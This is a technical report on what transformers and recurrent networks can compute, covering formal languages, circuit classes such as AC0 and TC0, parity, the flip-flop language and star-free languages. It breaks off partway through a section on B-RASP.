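# Parallelism in transformers and the formal languages they can recognise

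## Reading a string all at once or one symbol at a time

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, such as a text, by letting every position gather information from other positions several times. Nearly all large language models are transformers. Before them, the usual network for text was the recurrent neural network (RNN), which goes through the sequence in order and keeps a running summary of what came before. The two designs differ in how much of their work can happen at once, which affects how fast they train and what they can compute.

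Theorists use formal languages to study what neural networks can compute. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2024) defines an alphabet as a finite, non-empty set of symbols, a string as a finite sequence of those symbols, and a formal language as any set of such strings. One example, usually written a\*b\*, is the set of strings of a's and b's in which no a comes after a b. A network recognises a language if it accepts every string in the language and rejects every other string, at every length.

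Recognition in this sense concerns expressivity, which is what a network can compute with some setting of its weights, whether or not training finds that setting. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) treats expressivity as a prerequisite for learning, because better training cannot help if no setting of the weights works.

### Recurrence and attention

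Both kinds of network begin by turning each symbol, or token, into a vector, a list of numbers. Call the vector for the t-th token xₜ. An RNN also holds a second vector, the hidden state hₜ, and updates it once per token:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

The function f is the same at every step, and training sets its weights. In a classical RNN, f is nonlinear, for instance hₜ = tanh(A hₜ₋₁ + B xₜ + c), where A and B are matrices and c is a vector. (Linear RNNs, which a later section covers, drop the tanh.) After the last token, the network computes its answer from hₙ. Since each state depends on the one before it, the network needs n sequential steps to process n tokens, however many processors it has.

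A transformer keeps one vector per position and has no running state. It passes all n vectors through a stack of layers, and each layer turns n vectors into n new ones. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, write out the computation, which in slightly simplified notation goes as follows for position i:

1. Multiply each position's vector by three learned matrices to get a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ.
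2. Score every position j against position i: sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d, where d is the length of the key vectors.
3. Turn the scores into weights that are positive and add up to 1, using the softmax function: αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(sᵢ₁) + … + exp(sᵢₙ)).
4. Take the weighted average of the values, αᵢ₁v₁ + … + αᵢₙvₙ, multiply it by a further learned matrix, and add the result to xᵢ. Call the sum yᵢ.
5. Apply a small feedforward network to yᵢ alone, W₂ max(0, W₁yᵢ + b₁) + b₂, and add the result to yᵢ.

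Steps 1 to 4 are self-attention, the only place where information moves between positions. A real layer runs several attention computations, called heads, in parallel and adds their results. It also rescales its vectors (layer normalisation), which many theoretical models leave out.

No position needs another position's output from the same layer, so with enough processors the whole layer takes a fixed number of steps. The number of sequential steps therefore depends on the number of layers and not on n. Counting each layer as one step, a 30-layer transformer needs 30 steps for a text of 1,000 tokens, while an RNN needs 1,000. This count treats the sum of n numbers in step 4 as a single step. On a machine that adds two numbers at a time, the sum takes about log₂ n steps, which is 10 for 1,000 tokens.

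Bahdanau and colleagues developed attention in 2015 as an addition to recurrence, so that a model could retrieve earlier data from a history of any length. Two years later, Vaswani and colleagues kept attention but removed recurrence in *Attention Is All You Need*. Kolaitis and Sengupta attribute the breakthrough to the realisation that a model need not process language in a fixed order or compress everything into one hidden state. They say this change helped models handle long-range relationships, made parallel training easier and allowed much larger systems.

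Parallelism can speed up training because the whole text is available from the start. A language model learns by predicting the next token at each position of a known text. An RNN can train on many texts at once, and the arithmetic within each update also runs in parallel, but it must still process each text one token at a time. Graphics processors can do thousands of multiplications at once, so this leaves much of their capacity unused.

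A transformer's prediction of the next token must not depend on that token. Language models therefore use a causal mask (also called a future mask), which sets sᵢⱼ to minus infinity whenever j comes after i, so that the weight αᵢⱼ becomes zero. Training still processes all positions in parallel, rather than one at a time as in recurrence, because the mask only removes terms from the sums. For example, position 500 in layer 3 uses the layer-2 vectors of positions 1 to 500, which layer 2 computed together. One pass through the layers gives predictions at all n positions.

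When generating text, however, a transformer writes one token at a time, much as an RNN does, because it must finish its pass over the first 500 tokens to produce token 501. Most of the following sections cover the theory of a single pass that ends in a yes or no. The report later covers chain of thought, in which the model writes intermediate tokens and reads them back before it answers.

Transformers gain parallelism by doing more total work. With a causal mask, each attention head scores n(n+1)/2 pairs of positions for a text of n tokens, which is 500,500 pairs for 1,000 tokens. Doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples this count but only doubles an RNN's work. An RNN's memory also stays the same size throughout, while a transformer keeps the vectors for every earlier position available.

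### Automata

The oldest way to rank formal languages goes by the machine that recognises them. A finite automaton has a finite set of states, one of which is the start state, and some of which count as accepting. A transition table δ gives the next state for each combination of current state and symbol:

qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, wₜ)

Here wₜ is the t-th symbol, and the automaton accepts if it ends in an accepting state. Finite automata recognise exactly the regular languages, which form the bottom level of the Chomsky hierarchy. The next level contains the context-free languages, such as balanced brackets, which require a stack, a memory where the machine can reach only the most recent item. Context-sensitive languages, one level higher, require working memory proportional to the input's length. The top level contains the languages that a Turing machine, which has unlimited memory, can recognise.

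Automata suit recurrent networks (RNNs) because the two updates have the same form. If the hidden state consists of m numbers with p bits each, it can take at most 2^(mp) values, so an RNN of fixed precision is a finite automaton, though often an enormous one. Conversely, a nonlinear f with enough units can store any transition table. RNNs whose numbers can grow with the input can recognise languages higher in the hierarchy. Theorists have matched the LSTM, a widely used RNN, with automata that have counters. In the 1990s, Siegelmann and Sontag matched RNNs of unlimited precision with Turing machines.

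These results assume strings of unbounded length. If the length is capped, every language is a finite set, and an automaton could store the whole list. Real transformers have a maximum length, perhaps 256,000 tokens, so one can object that the theory doesn't describe them. Strobl and colleagues reply that the maximum keeps growing, and that trained transformers already show some of the predicted failures on strings of 50 symbols or fewer. The reply seems reasonable, but an asymptotic theorem cannot show at what length a given limit starts to affect a given model.

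### The string aba in both networks

The language a\*b\* is simple enough to work through by hand. For example, a network should reject the input aba because its last a comes after a b.

An RNN needs a hidden state with three values: 0 for "only a's so far", 1 for "a b has appeared", and 2 for "an a has come after a b". On the string aba, the state starts at 0, stays there after the first a, moves to 1 at the b, and moves to 2 at the final a. Once the state reaches 2, it stays there whatever follows. The network accepts a string unless the state ends at 2. It takes one step per symbol, but three states are enough for strings of any length.

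A transformer with a causal mask can do it in two layers. Let bᵢ be 1 if position i holds a b and 0 if it holds an a. In the first layer, all queries and keys are zero, so all scores are equal and each position averages the values at itself and the positions before it. With bᵢ as the value, this average is the share of b's so far, which for the string aba is 0, 1/2 and 1/3. The feedforward network then computes max(0, average − bᵢ). At a b this is zero, since the average is never above 1. At an a it is the average itself, which is positive exactly when some b came earlier. For aba the results are 0, 0 and 1/3.

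In the second layer the last position averages these results and gets 1/9. The output layer negates this average and applies the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which gives a probability of about 0.47. By convention the network accepts if the probability is at least 1/2, so here it rejects. For aab the shares are 0, 0 and 1/3, but the last position holds a b, so all three results are 0. The probability is then exactly 1/2, and the network accepts.

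The same two layers work for longer strings if the arithmetic is precise enough. For a string of n symbols made up of a long run of a's, then b and a single a, the final average is only 1/n², which is one millionth at 1,000 symbols. A number format with a fixed number of bits will round this to zero at some length, and the network will then accept a string it should reject. The transformer takes fewer steps, but it needs more precise arithmetic as the input grows, at least when it works by averaging.

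### Circuits

A Boolean circuit is a better model of computation for this kind of network. It is a set of gates joined by wires without loops. The inputs are bits, each gate computes AND, OR or NOT of the bits that reach it, and one gate gives the output. The circuit's size is the number of gates. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which measures the time the circuit would take if every gate computed its value as soon as its inputs were ready.

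A circuit for a\*b\* can read a as 0 and b as 1. For every pair of positions i < j, an AND gate checks whether position i holds 1 and position j holds 0. An OR gate combines the results for all pairs, and a NOT gate inverts the answer. On 010, the code for aba, the AND gate for positions 2 and 3 outputs 1, so the circuit outputs 0. For strings of length n, the number of gates grows like n²/2, but the depth is always 4, provided that there is no limit on the OR gate's fan-in, the number of inputs it takes.

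A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so recognising a language takes a circuit family, with one circuit for each input length n. Nothing so far requires the circuits for different lengths to be related, so a family could have the right answer for each length built in. As an extreme case, Strobl and colleagues note that any language over the single symbol 1, even an undecidable one, has constant-depth circuits, because there is only one string of each length and its circuit need only output the correct constant. Uniformity rules this out by requiring that a single weak procedure, such as a Turing machine running in logarithmic time or memory, can determine the wiring of the circuit for any n. The a\*b\* family easily meets this requirement. A transformer that uses the same weights at every length has a similarly regular structure, so uniform circuits are the natural comparison.

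To simulate a transformer with circuits, Hao and colleagues build a small circuit for each operation within a layer and join these circuits layer by layer, in a 2022 argument that Kolaitis and Sengupta summarise. The number of layers is constant, so the total depth is too. The Chomsky hierarchy does not match transformers in this way, because it measures the memory a machine keeps as it reads, while a transformer can access the whole input at once.

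A language that is hard in one ranking can be easy in the other. No finite automaton can decide whether more than half the bits in a string are 1, because the count can grow without limit, but a very shallow circuit can if it has the right gates. Conversely, some regular languages that a finite automaton can recognise with only a few states probably have no constant-depth circuits of reasonable size. The section on permutations discusses one of these languages.

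### From AC0 to P

A complexity class is the set of problems solvable within a given budget of some resource. Five classes come up often in the theory of transformers, each contained in the next. Their circuits all have polynomial size, meaning the number of gates is at most some fixed power of n.

| Class | What it allows | Example problem | Strictly smaller than the next class? |
|---|---|---|---|
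| AC0 | Constant depth; AND, OR and NOT gates with any number of inputs | Do all a's come before all b's? | Yes |
| TC0 | AC0 plus majority gates | Are more than half the bits 1? | Open |
| NC1 | Depth proportional to log n; gates with at most two inputs | Is this formula of trues, falses, ands, ors and nots true? | Open |
| L | A Turing machine with working memory proportional to log n | Does a path connect these two nodes of an undirected graph? | Open |
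| P | A Turing machine running in polynomial time | Can this context-free grammar produce this string? | |

A majority gate outputs 1 when most of its inputs are 1. Constant-depth circuits with these gates can also sort numbers and multiply or divide integers. TC0 lies inside NC1 because a logarithmic-depth tree of two-input gates can replace each majority gate. Logarithmic memory is enough to hold a few pointers into the input. The class NC lies between L and P and contains the problems that polynomially many processors can solve in time bounded by a power of log n. It is the usual formal definition of problems that parallelise well.

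The last three problems in the table are complete for their classes. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it, meaning that a much weaker computation can translate instances of the other problem into instances of the complete one. A complete problem is therefore as hard as any in its class. Evaluating Boolean formulas is complete for NC1, so if someone found TC0 circuits for it, every problem in NC1 would have TC0 circuits too.

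Only the first inclusion is known to be strict. Furst, Saxe and Sipser showed in the early 1980s that AC0 circuits cannot compute majority. As Kolaitis and Sengupta point out, it is open whether TC0 equals P. No one has ruled out that constant-depth circuits with majority gates can solve every problem that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time, though hardly any theorist believes they can. Allender showed in 1999 that uniform TC0 cannot compute the permanent of a matrix, a relative of the determinant, but the permanent is probably harder than anything in P, so the result separates none of the five classes.

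Proving a separation is difficult because the proof must rule out every possible circuit of a given kind. Theorists have done this for AC0, with exponential lower bounds on size. For TC0, *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) describes superpolynomial bounds as a central open problem. The known bounds are even weaker for circuits of logarithmic depth with two-input gates. According to *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026), nobody has yet shown for any explicit function that the number of gates in such circuits must grow faster than the number of inputs.

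AI systems settled many old questions in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026, but apparently not whether any of the classes TC0, NC1, L and P differ. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results up to 7 October, includes a proof that random choices add nothing to what logarithmic memory can decide (L = RL = BPL), but no separation among those four classes. In November Anthropic and OpenAI each proved Valiant's conjecture VP ≠ VNP, which Aaronson calls a central algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). That theorem is about circuits that add and multiply, while the classes in the table use logical gates. P versus NP asks whether every problem with quickly checkable solutions is also quickly solvable. It was still open on 3 December, when Lance Fortnow wrote in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational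 Complexity, that the field had no good approaches to it.

Many of the limits in later sections are conditional for this reason. A typical theorem shows that a kind of transformer is in TC0, which means it cannot solve any NC1-complete problem unless TC0 = NC1. Most theorists strongly doubt that the two classes are equal, but no one has proved that they differ.

### What a theorem has to fix

Strobl and colleagues list ten ways in which definitions of a transformer differ across the literature, including where layer normalisation goes and what counts as accepting a string. Four of these differences matter most in what follows.

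The languages a transformer can recognise depend partly on its type of attention. Suppose three positions have scores 2, 2 and 1. Softmax attention, which real models use, gives them weights of about 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. Average hard attention splits the weight equally among the positions with the highest score, which gives 1/2, 1/2 and 0. Unique hard attention puts all the weight on one of those positions, say the leftmost, which gives 1, 0 and 0. Hao and colleagues proved that a transformer with unique hard attention recognises only languages in AC0, because it can retrieve a symbol but cannot take an average. Transformers with the other two types can average, and with moderate precision they recognise only languages in TC0.

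Average hard attention may be the idealisation closest to a real model. Softmax attention approaches it as the scores grow, and Merrill and colleagues argued in 2021 that trained transformers behave roughly that way. Softmax attention can also imitate most kinds of hard attention, so a construction that uses hard attention usually carries over to softmax. But a proof that unique hard attention fails at some task may not apply to a model that can average.

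Limited precision caused the trouble with long strings in the example above. With a fixed number of bits, a position cannot spread its attention evenly over a long enough input, because each weight 1/n rounds to zero, and transformers of this kind recognise only AC0 languages. Unlimited precision makes the model too powerful, because one number could encode an entire text. Most theorists settle on log precision, where the number of bits grows in proportion to log n. This is a mild assumption at practical lengths, since log₂ n is only about 18 for 256,000 tokens. Unique hard attention would have avoided the problem for a\*b\*, because each a could put all its attention on an earlier b, if there was one, and no quantity would shrink as the string grew.

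In encoders, every position can attend to every other, while decoders use the causal mask. The field moved from encoders such as BERT to decoders such as GPT and Claude because decoders generate text. But Kolaitis and Sengupta report that encoders are strictly more powerful than decoders that answer without a chain of thought. They add that proving limits on encoders directly would also yield new lower bounds for a type of constant-depth circuit that current techniques cannot handle, which may explain why the stronger unconditional results concern decoders. Some papers use a strict mask, which also prevents a position from attending to itself. This makes transformers with certain kinds of hard attention more expressive.

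Lastly, attention by itself ignores the order of the tokens. Without a mask or any position information in the vectors, the last positions of aabb and abab would have identical vectors, since both hold a b and attend to two a's and two b's. No such network could recognise a\*b\*. The usual remedy is to add a position encoding to each token's vector. The original transformer used sines and cosines of the position i at various frequencies, and theorists have also tried i itself, 1/i and i/n. The last depends on the input length n, which introduces a little non-uniformity.

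In 2023, Angluin and colleagues worked out exactly how position encodings affect which languages one kind of transformer can recognise. The model has a strict causal mask and hard attention that picks the rightmost position when scores tie. Without position encodings, it recognises exactly the star-free languages, a subclass of the regular languages that includes a\*b\* but not the set of strings of even length. Encodings made from sines and cosines let it also test a position's remainder after division by a fixed number, so it can recognise the strings of even length. Because so much depends on the definitions, one paper can correctly prove that transformers fail on a language while another correctly constructs a transformer that recognises it, as happened with parity.

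## Parity: is the number of ones even?

The parity language is the set of strings of 0s and 1s in which the number of 1s is even. A finite automaton needs only two states to recognise it, so a recurrent network needs only one bit of memory. The bit starts at 0, flips at every 1 and stays the same at every 0. On the string 10110 its values after the five symbols are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1. It ends at 1, which means that the number of 1s is odd, so the network rejects. The same rule works at any length. (A linear RNN can do this too if it can multiply its state by −1 at each 1, a condition that a later section covers.)

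Parity depends on every bit, because flipping any one of them changes the answer. The order of the bits doesn't matter, so a machine need not read them from left to right. A tree of two-input gates can compute the parity of pairs of bits, then of pairs of pairs, and so on, which takes 10 rounds for 1,000 bits. This is difficult for a transformer because its number of rounds stays fixed as the string grows.

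### Hard attention

*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2020) proved that transformers with unique hard attention cannot recognise parity. In these models, each head reads only the position with the highest score. For any such transformer, Hahn's proof fixes a small share of the input symbols so that the output depends on very few of the others.

For example, suppose a transformer has one layer and one head, which scores each 1 above each 0 and attends only to the highest-scoring position, choosing the leftmost if there is a tie. If the first symbol is fixed to 1, every position attends to it, whatever the other symbols are. The network takes its answer from the last position, so the answer depends only on the first and last symbols. The network therefore gives the same answer for 10000 and 11000, although only 10000 has an odd number of 1s.

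For the general case, Hahn ranks the input positions for each head by the highest attention score each position could get. If a position near the top of the ranking holds the symbol that gives it this score, the head never attends to anything ranked below it. Each of the n positions has several heads, so fixing separate symbols for every head would leave no symbols free. Hahn instead fixes symbols largely at random. The Lovász local lemma, a result from probability theory, then shows that some choice works for all the heads at once and still leaves, say, 99% of the symbols free.

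After this step, each vector in the first layer depends on a limited number of symbols. One can then treat the first layer as part of the input and repeat the argument on the second layer. When no layers are left, the output depends on at most c symbols, where c does not grow with n. A long enough string therefore contains a free symbol that can be flipped without changing the output, even though the flip changes the parity.

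The number c can be very large. If each vector depends on c symbols before a step, it can depend on up to c(2ᶜkH + 1) symbols after it, where H is the number of heads per layer and k is a constant that must be large for the proof to work. Even with one head and k = 10, c goes from 1 to 21 after one layer and to about 440 million after two. We therefore cannot use the theorem to predict the length at which a real model would start to fail.

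The argument also works only for some languages. For example, a transformer can recognise the strings that contain no 0 by using a head to detect any 0 and rejecting the string if there is one. Fixing a single symbol to 0 determines the correct answer for this language, so there is no contradiction if the output doesn't depend on the other symbols.

Hao, Angluin and Frank (2022), in *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers*, reached the same limit through circuits. A head with unique hard attention copies one vector from the layer below, so each vector only needs to record which symbols and positions went into it, which takes a number of bits proportional to log n for a string of length n. With one head per layer and strings of 1,000 symbols, their formula gives 22 bits at the input and 88 after two layers. A circuit of depth 3 and polynomial size can compute any function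 of so few bits with a look-up table. The circuit then compares all pairs of scores in parallel, picks the leftmost highest one and copies the corresponding vector. Each layer adds a constant depth, so the whole transformer is in AC0.

Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved in the 1980s that parity is not in AC0 by fixing inputs, a method that inspired Hahn's. The limit on unique hard attention is therefore unconditional, whereas many limits on stronger transformers assume that TC0 and NC1 differ. The limit also applies to softmax transformers with a fixed number of bits per number, since these are in AC0 too.

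AC0 is only an upper bound on what transformers with unique hard attention can recognise. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a proof by Barceló and colleagues that AC0 contains languages that no such transformer can recognise.

### Soft attention and the count of ones

Neither proof works for soft attention. A softmax head gives some weight to every position, so fixing a few symbols cannot stop its output from depending on the rest. And an average over many positions can take too many values for a look-up table of polynomial size.

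A different weakness of averaging is that each symbol in a long string has little influence on the average. If a head attends equally to n positions and the values are the bits themselves, the average is k/n, where k is the number of 1s. For 10110 this is 3/5, and flipping one bit changes it by 1/5. For 1,000 bits, one flip changes the average by only 0.001. Hahn proved that after any fixed number of layers with smooth operations, changing one symbol changes the final vector at the last position by at most a constant divided by n. A recurrent network does not have this problem, because one flipped bit flips its whole state.

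The outputs for even and odd strings therefore move closer together as n grows, and the network becomes less confident. Its cross-entropy, which measures how far its probabilities are from the right answers, approaches the level of guessing. But a network can answer correctly with very little confidence, so the bound does not show that soft attention fails at parity. Hahn explains that equally strong limits for soft attention may be too hard to prove, because showing that it cannot evaluate Boolean formulas would settle a long-open problem in circuit complexity.

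Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, then built a two-layer softmax transformer that recognises parity at every length. It puts a start token at position 0, and n counts this token as well. The position encoding contains i/n and a number that is +1 at even positions and −1 at odd ones. The network works as follows:

1. A head in the first layer attends equally to all positions and computes k/n.
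2. The feedforward network at each position i compares i/n with k/n. It outputs 1/n if i = k and 0 otherwise, which marks the position whose number equals the count of 1s.
3. In the second layer, one head gives more weight to odd positions and another gives more to even ones. The start token subtracts what the second head finds from what the first finds. The result is positive if the marked position is odd and negative if it is even.

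For 10110, n is 6 and k is 3, so the network marks position 3. With a moderate preference in the second layer, the first head gives this position a weight of 0.294 and the second gives it 0.040. The difference times the mark, 1/6, is about 0.042, which the sigmoid turns into a probability of 0.511 that the number of ones is odd. For 999 bits, the input to the sigmoid is about 1.5 millionths, so the probability differs from 1/2 only in the seventh decimal place. Chiang and Cholak ran the network on strings of up to 1,000 symbols, and it classified them all correctly.

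This transformer solves a harder problem than the recurrent network. It finds the exact number of 1s and then checks whether that number is even, while the recurrent network only tracks whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd.

Layer normalisation can restore the confidence. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by √(variance + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If ε is 0, the division scales even a tiny vector up to a standard size. Chiang and Cholak use this to make the cross-entropy as low as they like at every length. In practice, ε is positive. With the value of 10⁻⁵ they use in training, one normalisation can enlarge a difference at most about 316 times, so the confidence still fades on long strings.

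Confidence also fades for functions other than parity. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) show in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* that when ε is above 0, the transformers they study cannot keep a fixed margin between yes and no across all lengths for any function whose answer ever changes. This includes majority, which transformers learn well.

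The 2022 construction is unrealistic partly because its encoding i/n depends on the length of the whole string, which is not available at most positions under a causal mask. Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2025), in *A completely uniform transformer for parity*, removed this dependence with a three-layer network, but every position must be able to attend to every other. Yang and colleagues found a two-layer network that works with a causal mask, but it needs hard attention and ε = 0.

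In *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) avoid all these assumptions with four layers of softmax attention and no layer normalisation. Their network also finds position k and checks whether it is even. The attention score at position k is so much higher than the rest that softmax gives it nearly all the weight, so the output stays close to +1 or −1 at large n. This part works only if 1s are fairly rare, so an extra layer first divides the bits among a fixed number of strings, and separate heads compute the parity of each string.

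Hahn's 1/n bound does not limit this network because the bound's constant depends on the size of the position encodings, which here grow with the position. One of them is i¹⁰ at position i, or 10³⁰ at position 1,000. The network therefore needs precise arithmetic on very large numbers, even though polynomial growth is modest by the standards of theory.

The same paper proves that a one-layer transformer cannot recognise parity, even with unlimited precision. The proof uses average sensitivity, the number of bits whose flip would change the answer, averaged over all strings of length n. For parity this is n, the highest possible value. For majority it grows like √n and is about 25 at n = 1,000, because a single flip matters only when the count is close to half. In a one-layer transformer, each head's output is a ratio of two linear functions of the bits, so the final decision depends only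 on the signs of a fixed number of polynomials of fixed degree. A theorem of Kane shows that the average sensitivity of such a decision is at most √n times a power of log n, which is too low for parity.

### What training finds

The constructions show that transformers can express parity, but transformers may not learn it in training. Chiang and Cholak trained transformers with the same number of layers and heads as their solution, and the same position encodings. None learned parity under any settings they tried. They conclude that recognising a language, recognising it with low cross-entropy and learning it are three separate questions. Their network without layer normalisation recognises parity, but not with low cross-entropy, while the version with ε = 0 achieves both.

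*Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2022) compared transformers with recurrent networks, training both on strings of up to 40 symbols and testing them on lengths from 41 to 500. Simple RNNs and LSTMs scored 100% on parity. The best transformer from ten random starts with each of several position encodings scored 52%, where guessing gives 50%. The states of a trained RNN formed four clusters, one for each combination of the parity so far and the last symbol. The RNN had learned a finite automaton that computes parity, though two states would have been enough.

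Delétang and colleagues suspected that the position encodings were the cause, because a model trained on strings of up to 40 symbols was never trained on the encoding of position 150. This is probably part of the explanation. According to *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (2024), Ruoss and colleagues later got better results on the same tasks with randomised position encodings. But unfamiliar positions cannot explain why parity is harder than other tasks that depend on the whole string.

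Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, trace the difficulty to parity's high sensitivity. The construction above gives an intuition for why, since one weight in its first layer has to be exactly 1 for the average to equal k/n. If a string contains 500 ones and the weight is 1.002, the network marks position 501 instead of 500 and gives the wrong answer. With 5,000 ones, an error of 0.0002 is enough. Chiang and Cholak varied this weight and found that the loss rises and falls so fast that gradient descent, which follows the local slope, could hardly find the right value.

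Hahn and Rofin prove that no choice of weights avoids this brittleness on long inputs. They define sharpness as the average squared change in the output after a small random change to the weights. If a function's average sensitivity is proportional to n, the strings are long enough, and the vectors are wide compared with the number of layers, the sharpness does not go to zero, however small the weight change. This is because high sensitivity requires either very large weights or a layer normalisation that divides by a very small number. A slight change in the weights alters that small number a lot, which removes most of the sensitivity.

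They tested this by training transformers on one input length at a time, from 4 to 30, with ten runs for each length and function. Transformers can learn parity at such lengths, though not every run succeeds. In the successful runs, sharpness for parity rose steadily with length. For majority, the mean of the bits and a function that returns the first bit, sharpness was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose with length. In 39 successful runs on parity at length 25, sharpness jumped just as the loss dropped to zero. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) gives a related reason for the steepness, which is that the feedforward layer has to imitate a rapidly oscillating function.

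In another experiment, Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 strings of length 10, labelled by a random function. The transformers generalised to the remaining strings with lower sensitivity than the true function. This suggests that training favours insensitive functions in general, and that parity is the extreme case. However, the theory covers only encoders in the limit of long strings, and it describes the loss landscape but not the path training takes through it. Its bounds also assume position encodings of limited size, so they may not apply to the four-layer construction from 2026.

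Kövér and colleagues strengthen the case by studying what share of weight settings compute a given function. They prove that, with ε = 0, almost every random setting gives a transformer with many strings for which flipping any single bit leaves the answer unchanged, once the strings are long enough. Parity has no such strings, so the weights that recognise it with a fixed margin at all lengths have zero volume. They call such functions unlearnable, but the theorem alone does not establish this, because training can move towards a set of weights that random sampling would never hit. The theorem also covers the function that returns the first bit, which their own transformers learned reliably at moderate lengths. For parity, trained models did not reach the right pattern of sensitivity.

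The first-bit function also shows that training can overcome some of the dilution from averaging. When Chiang and Cholak trained transformers on strings of 10 symbols and tested them on strings of 1,000, accuracy was hardly better than guessing, because the weight on the first position shrank as the string grew. Multiplying all attention scores by log n fixed this completely. Hahn and Rofin's theorem implies that the same change, at least in the first layer, will not remove the difficulty with parity.

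*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (September 2026) still found the same gap. It trained transformers on versions of counting, majority and parity with a cap or threshold on the count, mostly on strings of up to 50 symbols. On longer strings, accuracy stayed above 96% for majority, but the transformers did not generalise robustly on parity. The paper links this to a hypothesis that transformers generalise to longer inputs on tasks that can be written in C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting and comparing.

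Parity becomes easy if the transformer can write down intermediate results. It can output the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on. Each new token depends only on the previous result and the next bit, so sensitivity at each step is constant. Hahn and Rofin found that sharpness stayed low even at lengths around 300. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer can learn parity efficiently when training includes intermediate steps. But writing one result per bit takes 1,000 sequential steps for 1,000 bits, as many as the recurrent network needs.

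## The flip-flop: recalling the last value written

Parity depends on every bit in the string, but many tasks depend only on the most recent value of something. The simplest such task is the flip-flop, named after an electronic circuit that stores one bit until a new one replaces it. In *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) turn it into a formal language whose strings alternate between instructions and bits. The instructions are w (write), i (ignore) and r (read). The first instruction is always w, and the bit after each r must equal the bit after the most recent w. For example, w 0 i 1 i 0 r 0 is in the language, but w 0 i 1 w 1 r 0 is not, because the last write stored a 1.

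An RNN can solve this by storing the last bit written. It replaces the stored bit after each w, keeps it after each i, and compares it with the next bit after each r. It must also store the last instruction, but a few states are enough for strings of any length.

A transformer can find the bit without carrying it from one position to the next. In the first layer, each bit attends to the instruction just before it. In the second layer, each r attends to the most recent bit that follows a w and copies it. For w 0 i 1 w 1 i 0 r, the bits at positions 2 and 6 follow a w, so the r at position 9 copies the 1 from position 6. If the string contains 100 reads, all 100 look-ups happen at the same time. Two layers are enough for a string of any length.

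This works because a write erases the effect of everything before it, so the result of a read depends only on the last write. In parity, a 1 flips the stored bit without erasing anything, so the result depends on all the earlier symbols.

### Star-free languages

*Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) proves that transformers with rightmost hard attention, a strict causal mask and no position encodings recognise exactly the star-free languages.

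The usual notation for regular languages builds them from single symbols using union, concatenation and the star, which repeats something any number of times. A language is star-free if one can build it using complement instead of the star, where the complement of a language contains all the strings outside it. The language (ab)\* is star-free even though it is written with a star here, because it is the complement of the strings that start with b, end with a, or contain aa or bb. But (aa)\*, the set of even-length strings of a's, has no star-free expression.

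The flip-flop language is also star-free. We can shorten the notation by treating each instruction and its bit as one symbol, such as "write 1" or "read 0", and dropping the ignored bits. A string then breaks the rule if it contains a write 1 and a later read 0 with no writes between them, or the same with the bits swapped. The stretch between them can be described without a star, because the strings without writes are the complement of the strings that contain a write.

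Two kinds of logic define the same class of languages. One is first-order logic with order, whose statements about positions are built from "position x holds an a", "x comes before y", "and", "or", "not", "there is a position" and "for every position". One condition for the flip-flop is that every position x holding a read 1 has an earlier position y holding a write 1, with no write 0 between them. The logic can also define neighbours as two positions with no position between them. *Logical Languages Accepted by Transformer Encoders with Hard Attention* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2023) uses this to define the strings ab, abab, ababab and so on. McNaughton and Papert proved in 1971 that first-order logic with order defines exactly the star-free languages.

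Linear temporal logic has no variables, and each formula is true or false at a single position. The formula "φ since ψ" is true at position i if ψ is true at some earlier position j and φ is true at every position between j and i. For example, "(not write 0) since write 1" means that the latest write stored a 1. Kamp proved in 1968 that temporal logic and first-order logic with order define the same languages. Barceló and colleagues point out that temporal logic is easier to translate into a transformer, because a first-order formula can involve several positions at once. A temporal formula's truth value at each position fits into that position's vector.

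### From a formula to an attention head

Yang and colleagues connect temporal logic to transformers through B-RASP, a small programming language whose only values are true and false. It is based on RASP, which Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in 2021 in *Thinking Like Transformers*. RASP has the same basic operations as a transformer, so a programmer can write an algorithm for a transformer without choosing the weights by hand.

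A variable in B-RASP holds one truth value for each position. The program starts with variables that record which symbol each position holds, and it computes new ones with two kinds of operation. One kind combines variables at the same position with and, or and not, which is a job for the feedforward network. The other is attention:

P(i) := ▶ⱼ [j < i, S(j)] V(j) : D(i)

This finds the rightmost position j before i where S is true and copies the value of V there into P(i). If there is no such position, P(i) gets the default value D(i).

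The formula "φ since ψ" becomes a single attention operation:

P(i) := ▶ⱼ [j < i, (not φ(j)) or ψ(j)] ψ(j) : false

The head attends to the most recent position where φ is false or ψ is true. If ψ is true there, φ must be true at every position in between, so the formula is true at i. If ψ is false there, φ is also false there and ψ has not been true since, so the formula is false at i.

The search condition for "(not write 0) since write 1" is "write 0 or write 1", which any write satisfies. The head therefore finds the latest write and checks whether it stored a 1. The table shows this for a string whose last read is wrong.

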